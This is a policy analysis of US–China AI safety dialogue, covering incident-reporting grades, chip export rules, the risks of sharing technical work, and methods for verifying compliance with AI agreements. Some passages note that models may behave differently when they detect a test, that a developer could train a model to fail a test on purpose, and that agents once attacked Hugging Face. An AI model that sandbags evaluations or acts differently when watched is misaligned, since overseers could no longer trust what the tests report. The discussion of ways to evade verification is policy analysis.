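Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the US and Chinese governments should first agree on what they are trying to prevent. Its article, republished by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposes shared categories and grades of AI risk. According to the article, officials can't coordinate on anything more complicated until they agree which situations count as major risks and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control.

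The article then calls for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It argues that without notices, the two countries would have no record of cases from which to see how the risks were changing. These are Yuyuan Tantian's own proposals for the November dialogue, although a person involved in China's negotiations told the account that both countries planned to discuss specific problems then.

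Grades could also settle the disagreement over when to use the channel, because each grade could have its own response. A break-in that did no damage might require written notice within a day, while the closure of a hospital might require a phone call within an hour. An incident that involved nuclear command systems would go straight to the presidents. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that communication in such a case should quickly reach the two leaders. Officials would then spend the first hours handling the incident instead of deciding whether to call.

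A government could still choose a low grade to avoid embarrassment. Yuyuan Tantian wants some consequence for a side that fails to report, but doesn't explain who would impose it. Sisson separates accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. Neither government would report its own secret operations, so shared grades would mainly cover accidents at companies and perhaps attacks by criminals.

The American side may also move slowly. California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that the state could go first while federal cooperation took longer. California could improve its own reporting law, which would supply part of what the channel lacks. But it can't speak for the United States in a crisis, and many frontier incidents could affect systems outside the state.

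### How much further the two governments can go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each country has reason to worry that cooperation will help the other in the race. McGuire still thinks the dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks, according to VOA.

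Other American analysts also have modest expectations. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home.

Chan and Bessent both link the United States' willingness to hold talks with its confidence that it is ahead. If Chinese models caught up, Washington might become less willing to discuss their dangers just as those dangers grew. It might instead want talks more, as it did with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons.

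The chip controls of November 2026 show how the competition affects the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It took effect three days later, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Earlier controls mainly restricted the sale of chips to China, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre in a third country. The new rule limits this by requiring suppliers to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or owned by a Chinese parent, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced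 Computing* (2026). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with.

An Nvidia H100 chip has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit of 12,000,000 equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the Network's first joint test, on more than 16,000 H100s, over 20 times the limit. A Chinese laboratory could run many safety tests on 750 H100s but would struggle to train a frontier model on them.

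The rule also affects countries whose participation a universal framework would need. It requires licences for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are WAICO founders, and Singapore belongs to the Network. Their governments may reasonably ask why they should adopt American safety tests while the United States treats their countries as likely smuggling routes.

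The rule creates a problem for Bessent because BIS (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" his department and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), sees this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement inside the American government over whether to issue the rule. For Chinese negotiators, the man offering to exchange testing methods also leads the department that wrote the latest restrictions. They could suspect that questions about how China tests its models are meant to find out how good the models are.

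American officials try to keep the subjects separate. Greer said in September that chips were not part of the talks, and Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. China finds them harder to separate, as its complaint in Geneva showed. Its foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Still, Xi met Trump on the day the rule took effect, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. The controls have not stopped the dialogue so far, but they probably make it harder to move from general statements to exchanging technical information.

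This favours a version of McGuire's view that allows for shared risk levels. The two countries can agree to require notice within a day of a break-in by an AI agent without giving up chips or revealing how they train models. Exchanging detailed test results would require much larger concessions. If the governments can't settle even the reporting terms in the next few sessions, McGuire will probably have been right about how little cooperation the relationship can support.

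The channel would also have to keep working during a crisis over an unrelated issue. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 it declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Relations could come under strain again as early as January, when the new Congress takes office and the trade truce expires. Democrats have signalled that they will push for stricter chip controls.

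## Which technical work can rival states share?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects American and Chinese officials to exchange best practices for testing AI models. In an April 2025 analysis, Bucknall and colleagues judged that testing is one of the harder subjects for rivals to share, and that working on verification or writing common procedures would be less risky.

Existing safeguards are too general to settle such questions. A university that works with a foreign laboratory may check its partner against sanctions lists and look up whether export controls cover the field. Few of these checks consider what a particular kind of AI research would give away. Bucknall and colleagues therefore name four risks:

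1. **Advancing AI everywhere.** Some safety techniques also make models perform better. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer.
2. **Helping a rival more than oneself.** This matters most to the country in the lead.
3. **Exposing sensitive information.** To estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a power grid, researchers have to know the grid's weak points.
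4. **Giving a hostile partner a chance to do harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software, or misuse shared computers.

They rate each risk in four areas of work. No rating is worse than moderate.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
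| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

### The reasoning behind the ratings

Verification research might look for a way to confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model. Such a check rarely improves the model because it only tests what the developer already claims. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification, is a partial exception because it might reveal properties the developers didn't know about. Rivals can avoid helping each other this way by checking only properties they all already know. The Open Skies Treaty set a similar limit by allowing observation flights to carry only certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

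It is harder to limit what an inspector sees. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips will also see its security systems. Engineers who design a device to check a chip may need to know a lot about the chip, though some proposed devices would work without that knowledge. A partner could also build a backdoor into the checking tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

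Protocols are written procedures, such as a definition of an incident or a common format for companies' safety frameworks. People who write them mostly codify what is already known, which does little to advance AI. They can leave out national security practices and subjects where one side knows much more than the other. For example, two countries could agree on how an outsider checks that a company protects its model weights, while the company keeps its defences secret.

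Rival states can write procedures together without access to each other's AI systems, so there is little to sabotage. A country can still push for standards that favour its own companies, as critics accuse China of doing at the ITU. Bucknall and colleagues regard Chinese misuse of standard-setting as the exception and rate the risk as minimal. That rating seems slightly low, since a definition that exempted one side's most common failures could do lasting damage.

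Infrastructure means the shared computers and software that safety researchers use. A package that speeds up safety experiments could also speed up other AI research, but one more would add little to the software that already exists. A rival could use a shared system to improve its own models, though its partners would be more likely to notice than if it worked alone. Disclosure and sabotage are bigger worries, because building on a national computing system may reveal how that system works, and a partner could divert a research cluster to harmful projects. These risks vary widely with the type of infrastructure. Testing software like Inspect, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses, exposes far less than a jointly owned cluster would.

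Evaluations measure a model without directly improving it, although developers may compete to raise their scores on a hard new test. But the elicitation methods used in evaluations also make a model more useful. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A rival that learned such a method in a joint exercise could use it the same day.

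Unlike tests for biased answers, tests of a model's hacking or weapons skills draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard. A hostile partner could do little with a list of test questions but more with access to an unreleased model, though it would struggle to misuse that access completely unnoticed.

Verification and protocols seem less difficult to share than evaluations because partners can largely decide in advance what to reveal. An evaluation is meant to discover something, so neither side knows beforehand what it will reveal.

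Bucknall and colleagues rated the risks of cooperation but did not weigh its benefits. A joint evaluation that revealed a model able to help start a pandemic could justify much more risk than a shared glossary. The researchers don't claim that their lists of risks and areas are complete, and they don't advise rivals to avoid infrastructure or evaluations. The ratings are their own judgements, made without a scoring formula. One of the two lead authors, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum, which supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety and so has an interest in cooperation.

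### An incident form and a weapons test

Suppose the United States and China agree on a one-page form for reporting AI incidents. It records when the incident happened, what kind of system was involved, what the system did without permission, what harm followed and whether anyone has stopped it. Bucknall and colleagues class incident standards as protocols. The form fits that class because the blank page contains no secrets and wouldn't help anyone build a better model. The main danger is that one government bargains for a definition of "incident" that spares its own companies.

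A completed form is more sensitive because, like a notice sent through the incident channel, it may contain details of an unrepaired flaw that could help an attacker.

Suppose rival states jointly test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. They might run an uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who have only ordinary sources such as a search engine. If 12 of 40 participants with the model completed a difficult laboratory step, and only 4 of 40 without it did, the model would have tripled the success rate from 10 to 30 per cent.

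The result alone wouldn't improve any model, but the work behind it could expose a lot:

- To find the model's best performance, testers would refine their prompts, and a rival could reuse those prompts. The score would also give anyone trying to build a dangerous model a measure of progress.
- To choose the step and mark the answers, each government's experts would have to show which parts of weapons work they consider hardest. The marking guide might itself help an attacker.
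- If testers used a version of the model without safeguards, a hostile partner could ask it questions that had nothing to do with the study.

The "moderate" rating for exposing sensitive information covers all evaluations, including tests for biased answers. A joint weapons test would surely deserve a higher rating.

According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the US national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. The US executive order of June 2026 also calls for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. It is hard to imagine the United States allowing Chinese scientists into either process, and a biological test would probably be just as closed.

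The two governments could share the procedure for a test without sharing the test itself. They would agree on the number of participants, the comparison group and how large a difference counts as a warning. Each would then test its own country's models and report only whether a model had reached that threshold. This would in effect turn most of the evaluation into a protocol, but each government would still need a reason to believe the other's report.

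Rival states could also share safeguards. The National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that flag dangerous nuclear conversations, and are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Giving a rival a similar classifier might be safer than giving it the test questions used to develop it, though the classifier would still give clues about which subjects worry American experts.

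### Friends and rivals need different starting points

The Network's deepest joint work is on evaluations, one of the two areas that rivals would find harder to share, so this work is difficult to extend to China. Incident reporting and verification would be easier to share, but the Network's members have no common incident form and have done no comparable joint work on verification.

The mismatch is smaller for the Network's past tests, which relied mostly on public material. Its 2026 guidance is a protocol, since it codifies what members had learned. Bucknall and colleagues also expect little leakage from basic research into the science of testing.

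Casper and Mindermann call research on managing AI's risks "often an area of mutual interest", at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. Their priorities include shared reporting of serious cyber incidents and uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people develop biological weapons. Rivals can coordinate on uplift studies without collaborating, by agreeing that the studies are urgent and then running them separately. But Casper and Mindermann also say that sharing much of what researchers learn has "little to no competitive cost". That may be true of incident reports, but it is too optimistic for uplift studies.

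### Where the two countries' documents overlap

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies and rates their overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. The overlap was strong or moderate on several concerns, including the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms.

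A shared concern is a reasonable place to start a conversation, but it is little evidence of what either side would be willing to show the other. Documents also go out of date. President Trump revoked one of the American documents, President Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025.

Companies' safety frameworks differ more than these shared concerns suggest. Western laboratories define dangerous capabilities and test for them, while Chinese ones acknowledge such tests but had not adopted them systematically by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the main exception. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes how it evaluated models in seven areas of severe risk, and outside observers found the laboratory's methods closer to American and British ones. Its guiding idea is that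 safety and capability should advance at the same rate.

American frameworks are more complete than Chinese ones, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Companies in both countries would therefore have to do new work to set common thresholds. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* cites the frontier risk frameworks published in China and the United Arab Emirates as evidence that the major powers are beginning to agree on catastrophic risks. They may well be agreeing on which risks to list, but not yet on how much of each risk to accept.

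### What negotiators and experts would discuss first

Before the September 2026 summit, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 topics for official talks in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China, and six came from unofficial talks on AI safety. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks would make real progress) and for its value in reducing serious risks.

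Both groups thought the topics were valuable, but the former officials gave only two a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. People from the unofficial talks were more hopeful about almost every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were AI-enabled chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats; biosecurity controls on models; misuse by non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

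The poll was small, and its respondents were Kimmel's contacts and people they referred. In a group of six, one person changing a score from 2 to 5 raises the average by half a point. The poll also had a group of American officials but no equivalent Chinese group, so it can't show what Beijing would find feasible.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in China considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising subject for early cooperation and suggests starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse. For malfunctions of advanced systems, Xiao sees room for agreement on testing methods and incident reports, and proposes a joint technical group that meets regularly. Child protection and the effects of AI on jobs may be the least politically sensitive subjects.

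The Asia Society also thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for early technical exchange, because neither government wants such capabilities to spread to others. It is more cautious than Xiao about cyber risks. Washington has accused China of hacking American infrastructure, which makes discussing AI-assisted attacks awkward. The two views are easier to reconcile if the talks treat fixing software flaws separately from cyberattacks. Fixing a flaw in software that both countries use helps both, as Kimmel's former officials seem to have recognised.

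The diplomatic lists put biological and nuclear threats near the top, while Bucknall and colleagues treat tests for the same threats as especially sensitive. Both can be right, because the lists are about whether governments have a common interest and the technical analysis is about what their scientists might give away. Washington and Beijing could agree to keep weapons advice away from terrorists, and even require similar safeguards, without letting each other's scientists see the test questions.

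Nobody has yet asked a large group of experts in both countries the same questions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes such a survey, covering the main AI risks and the best ways to reduce them. According to the paper, the survey would probably produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but some experts would probably find unexpected agreement with experts in the other country.

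### The case for sharing nothing

The main difficulty in sharing safety research with a rival is that safety makes AI more usable. A government that can't trust its AI agents to follow orders will hesitate to use them in its armed forces, and it has less reason to hesitate if another country teaches it how to control them. On this view, even pure safety research can strengthen a rival, and the country in the lead has the most to lose.

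Talks can also reveal more than the participants intend. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that even unofficial meetings might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or disclose what one side can already do.

American critics described by Kimmel also doubt China's motives. They think Beijing has an incentive to concede little and to let long negotiations delay changes it doesn't want. They point to its slow enforcement of earlier cyber and trade promises, and to Chinese companies' use of distillation (training a model on the output of a better one). During Xi's state visit in 2015, the two countries agreed not to support commercial cyber theft, but the agreement was short-lived and impossible to enforce.

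In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment accepts that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now but still favours limited exchanges. Under his approach, "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces risks for its own reasons and shares selected warnings and methods, without having to trust the other. Experts who question their counterparts for a few hours can usually tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if they can't tell what it will do. Without such contact, each government may race harder because it assumes the other is ignoring safety.

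Sheehan admits that learning how to test for a capability can be close to learning how to build it. As a rule of thumb, a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. The rule is sensible, but nobody can measure "25 per cent safer", and a technique's effect on capability may become clear only later. Anyone who judged human feedback training in its early years, for example, could easily have underestimated how much it would improve commercial chatbots.

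Refusing to cooperate also has risks. An unsafe agent from either China or the United States could damage the other country's networks. The side that is supposedly behind may also provide useful help. According to Xiao, an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

American and Chinese researchers already share some AI safety knowledge. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and kept that position in the data Bucknall and colleagues used, which exclude 2023 and 2024. Xiao reports that direct contact has since become harder, partly because researchers fear that attending a meeting could complicate their later travel.

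*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that competition shortens the time researchers have to study each level of capability before the next one arrives. If developers replaced their models twice as fast, twelve months of study would become six. This is a good reason to slow the race, but it supports technical exchanges only if those exchanges slow it, and there is no evidence yet that they do.

The case against cooperation holds for a joint weapons test, where the methods are dangerous and a partner's good faith matters a great deal. It is much weaker for a shared form for reporting incidents, which gives a rival almost nothing it could use to build a better model. If Beijing only wanted to stall, that would become clear after only a few sessions on a one-page form. Sheehan would also leave the talks if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in return for looser chip controls.

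The two governments define their terms differently, as critics complain, and that is a reason to start with the form. The 2015 agreement on cyber theft depended on judging intent, and neither side trusted the other to do that. A form can cover what an agent did and when, and the victim's own records could confirm part of the answer.

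## Could countries check that others keep to an agreement?

A promise about how a company trains, tests or releases its models is harder to check than an incident report, because the company controls most of the evidence. Countries could check some of these promises now by letting each other's inspectors into data centres and laboratories. Tools for checking them without revealing secrets exist mostly as designs and small pilots.

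### What three simple rules would require

Suppose States A and B, from the port example, agree on three rules:

1. Report every training run of more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros, counting each addition or multiplication).
2. Put every frontier model through an agreed test before release.
3. Stop work on any model that reaches an agreed risk threshold.

Under the first rule, State B has to check that A's reports are accurate and that A hasn't left any runs out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for missing runs into two parts. B must account for how A uses the data centres B knows about and rule out hidden ones.

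To check that A has kept the second rule, B needs to know that the model A tested is the one A's customers use, and that the testers followed the agreed method.

The third rule is the hardest to check, because B has to be sure that work on the model has stopped everywhere. It also depends on the checks on the first two rules, because a developer could avoid having to stop by training on hidden chips or by training the model to do badly on the test.

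Even perfect checks would show only whether a country had obeyed the rules. Baker and colleagues point out that it is a separate question whether the rules set the right limit, such as a certain number of operations or a certain test score.

### The size of a training run

The size of a run depends on four numbers:

operations = chips × top speed of each chip × utilisation × running time in seconds

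Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Suppose A declares a run on 2,500 Nvidia H100s, each with a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. They run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation:

2,500 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 = 8.64 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 14 per cent below the limit, so A wouldn't have to report it. The table shows what would happen if A also used chips it hadn't declared.

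| Undeclared share of all chips used | Chips actually used | Operations | Must A report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 8.64 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 10 per cent | 2,778 | 9.60 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 20 per cent | 3,125 | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 50 per cent | 5,000 | 1.73 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Fewer than 400 undeclared chips would take A over the limit. A could also exceed it using only its declared chips, since running them at 50 per cent utilisation, or for 125 days, would again bring the total to 1.08 × 10²⁵. An inspector who counted every chip correctly could therefore still miss a run that A should have reported.

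The lower the limit on training, the fewer chips a cheat would have to hide to break it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four limit training, with outright bans that begin at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. At the speed and running time used here, a cheat would need about 290 H100s to reach the lowest threshold and about 290,000 to reach the highest.

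### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

A would first declare its data centres. Inspectors would then visit them to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think countries could start this immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as deployable now, but warns that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

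New AI chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Almost all advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, three firms make the fast memory the chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden stocks of existing chips only once, when the agreement began.

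Finding the chips would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect that further work would leave about a million unexplained. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has found the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

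Satellites can help find big data centres, which need unusual cooling equipment. In one test, a program that examined images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s use, but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside, so the 400 extra chips in the example would be easy to hide.

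A state that actively concealed its work might be able to hide much larger sites too. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. In 100 days, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run about 35 times the reporting limit.

Smuggling makes any count of chips less reliable. In November 2026, President Trump ordered action against companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China. It was the third time that year he had authorised such a step, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*.

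Inspections reveal where a country's data centres are, how large they are and some of their security measures. Remote inspection could keep foreign inspectors off the site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses live video tours in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera, and describes them as relatively well established but still relatively invasive. The paper also suggests using export controls to test methods that a wider AI agreement would need later.

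### Keeping accounts of computing time

A chip count sets an upper limit on what a country can train, but doesn't show what the chips are doing. To check that, Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting. A data centre records its jobs, proves that enough of the records are true, and shows that the remaining chip time is too short for a forbidden training run.

A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 24 million chip-hours available over 100 days, where a chip-hour is one chip running for an hour. A training run of 10²⁵ operations at 40 per cent utilisation needs about 6.9 million. If the country being checked can prove how it used 95 per cent of the chip-hours, only 1.2 million are unaccounted for, which is too few for the centre to have done the run by itself.

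Six such centres would together have 7.2 million unexplained chip-hours, which is enough. Whether A could use them for a single run depends on how well developers can train one model across distant sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes that they will be able to do so with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption is correct, inspectors must add up the unexplained time across the whole country.

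B could check the records by repeating some of the declared jobs and comparing the results. Power meters could show whether the declared jobs account for all the electricity the chips used. But to repeat a job, B needs A's code, data and perhaps model weights. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a data centre that both countries have verified, where computers could do the checking without revealing either country's material to the other.

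A cheat could disguise training as a permitted job, or write code that gives the expected answers when the verifier repeats part of the job. Countries are a long way from having a system that could withstand this. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its pilot, which repeats jobs on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the field, but its claims about the pilot are modest.

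### Devices attached to chips or built into them

Monitoring devices could collect the evidence automatically. A network tap, for example, copies the data that chips exchange so that a secure computer can compare it with the declared job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic between a cluster and the outside world. This would provide raw evidence of what the cluster did without requiring either country to trust a chip made by the other.

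A simpler method would be to limit data traffic. A model sends out a small amount of text when it answers a user, but chips that train a model together exchange far more data. If inspectors tightly limited the connections in and out of a group of 128 chips, the group could still serve customers but couldn't usefully join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think countries could do this with small changes to existing technology and without seeing any code.

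Features built into the chips could ultimately give the most precise evidence, according to Baker and colleagues. A chip could keep a protected log of its work, or prove roughly where it is by how quickly it responds to servers around the world. Each chip would sign its messages with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

These devices could reveal very little if they work as planned, but a flawed or dishonest one could reveal almost everything. A manufacturer could build in a backdoor, so China would have good reason to worry about a monitoring feature designed by an American chipmaker. Attached devices have the advantage that both countries could inspect them and fit them to chips already in use.

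In 2026 engineers are still testing the parts of a verification system. Amodo reports that the start-up Lucid Computing has fitted devices to racks of H100 servers, and that a government-funded team is trying to defeat those devices. The team will publish its results even when a device fails, so the results should be more useful than a developer's own demonstration.

Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people at a Berkeley workshop mostly agreed on a first design, which combines attached devices with a secure cluster that lets very little data out. Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of money and skilled people.

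### Audits that a rival can trust

The testing rule requires a different kind of proof. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, where an agreed program can run without exposing its data. A's model and B's test could both be loaded into this area. B would learn the score but not the weights, and A wouldn't see the test questions. The system would also produce a digital fingerprint of the model, which B could later compare with the model on sale.

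Dong, of Tsinghua University, supports this general approach in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, writing that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of some specific claims, but proving that a large model took a particular test is much harder. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions to be available soon but warned that current chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

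A genuine score from the right model could still be misleading, since some models behave differently when they detect a test. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) concludes that measuring what frontier models can do remains difficult, although evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed progress. For now, sealed tests are better at establishing which model was tested than at showing whether that model is safe.

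Evaluators could see more if they worked inside the company developing the AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving independent evaluators ongoing access to a company's training systems. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers an AI service to the public. Chinese rules don't give outside evaluators a permanent place in a laboratory. Both approaches could help a country check its own companies, but a rival would still have to trust that country's evaluators or regulators.

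### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Large training runs need many staff, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use. Staff reports could expose a hidden data centre, a false record or a faked test. They propose a private channel limited to breaches of the agreement, so that staff could report one without publishing trade secrets. Inspectors could also interview employees separately and look for contradictions.

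These methods depend heavily on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A few hundred engineers in a commercial company would find it hard to keep a violation secret for a year. A small military team might manage it, especially in a country where whistleblowers risk prison.

Intelligence agencies don't need another country's permission to check whether it is keeping to an agreement, and they already watch foreign AI programmes. But a government that accuses another of breaking the agreement might be unable to show its evidence to anyone else without exposing an agent or an intercepted message. The accused government could then deny the accusation, and other members of the agreement would have to decide which government to believe.

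### How long it would take

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that countries couldn't yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They were much less hopeful about AI weapons, because no army wants a rival to examine its weapons. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of attached device in under two years, but that most other methods would take longer. Baker and colleagues gave no date, but expected cheats to be able to get around the devices until researchers had made substantial progress.

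The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, is more optimistic. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a proposal for what Axios' *First look* (2026) calls a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. According to a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the technology would take one to two years to develop.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could check each other's compliance without waiting for new technology. Under its plan, each country's inspectors would work inside the other's leading AI companies, where they could read internal messages, code and computing records, and question staff. The article says this would expose trade secrets, but argues that spies can steal most of them anyway.

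These estimates differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what states will reveal. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover it. AI Frontiers assumes that a frightening enough event would make governments accept very open inspections. Its plan could work quickly for known companies after such an event, but it seems unrealistic in ordinary times. A government that restricts a rival's access to chips is unlikely to let the rival's officials see its companies' code, even if those companies guard it poorly.

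According to AI Frontiers, chipmakers' sales records should expose any large hidden project, but Koopmanschap and Barten think detecting undeclared sites is the part of an agreement most likely to fail. About a million chips are unaccounted for, which favours the second view, at least until somebody traces them.

The problem will grow while engineers work on it, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing required halved every year, a model that took 2,900 H100s to train in 100 days would take about 90 after five years, few enough to fit in the container that satellites can't distinguish. Plan A estimates that countries will no longer be able to track the relevant computing after about ten years.

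How much this matters depends on what one secret project could achieve. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that in the 2030s a single cheat might use banned methods to develop superintelligence within a week. Fear of that could lead others to cheat first. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a response from inside the Plan A project, describes the collapse of the deal as a bigger danger than a covert project. Both views depend on guesses about future AI. A check that caught most violations would still be useful for a more modest rule, such as a requirement to report large training runs.

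### "Pacing the Frontier" and plans to build the tools

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They used "automated" to mean that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

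Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees wanted governments to be able to slow development if they ever had to. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Anthropic had gone further in June by calling for a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

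IFP, an American think tank, found that the letter gave little specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" could mean many different policies. It proposed a narrower meaning, in which governments would identify dangerous kinds of automated research and set a threshold for them. Above the threshold, companies would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading the AI they already had.

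An agreement that treats safety research differently from research that makes models more powerful would be harder to check than a limit on the size of a training run. An inspector can count the operations in a run, but would have to understand a research project to tell whether it made a model safer or more powerful, and many projects do both.

IFP also proposed a programme to build the tools. CAISI, the American institute in the Network, would lead a consortium with industry, arrange test sites and prizes, and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work. An earlier proposal, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), would place research on verifying AI treaties in one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories.

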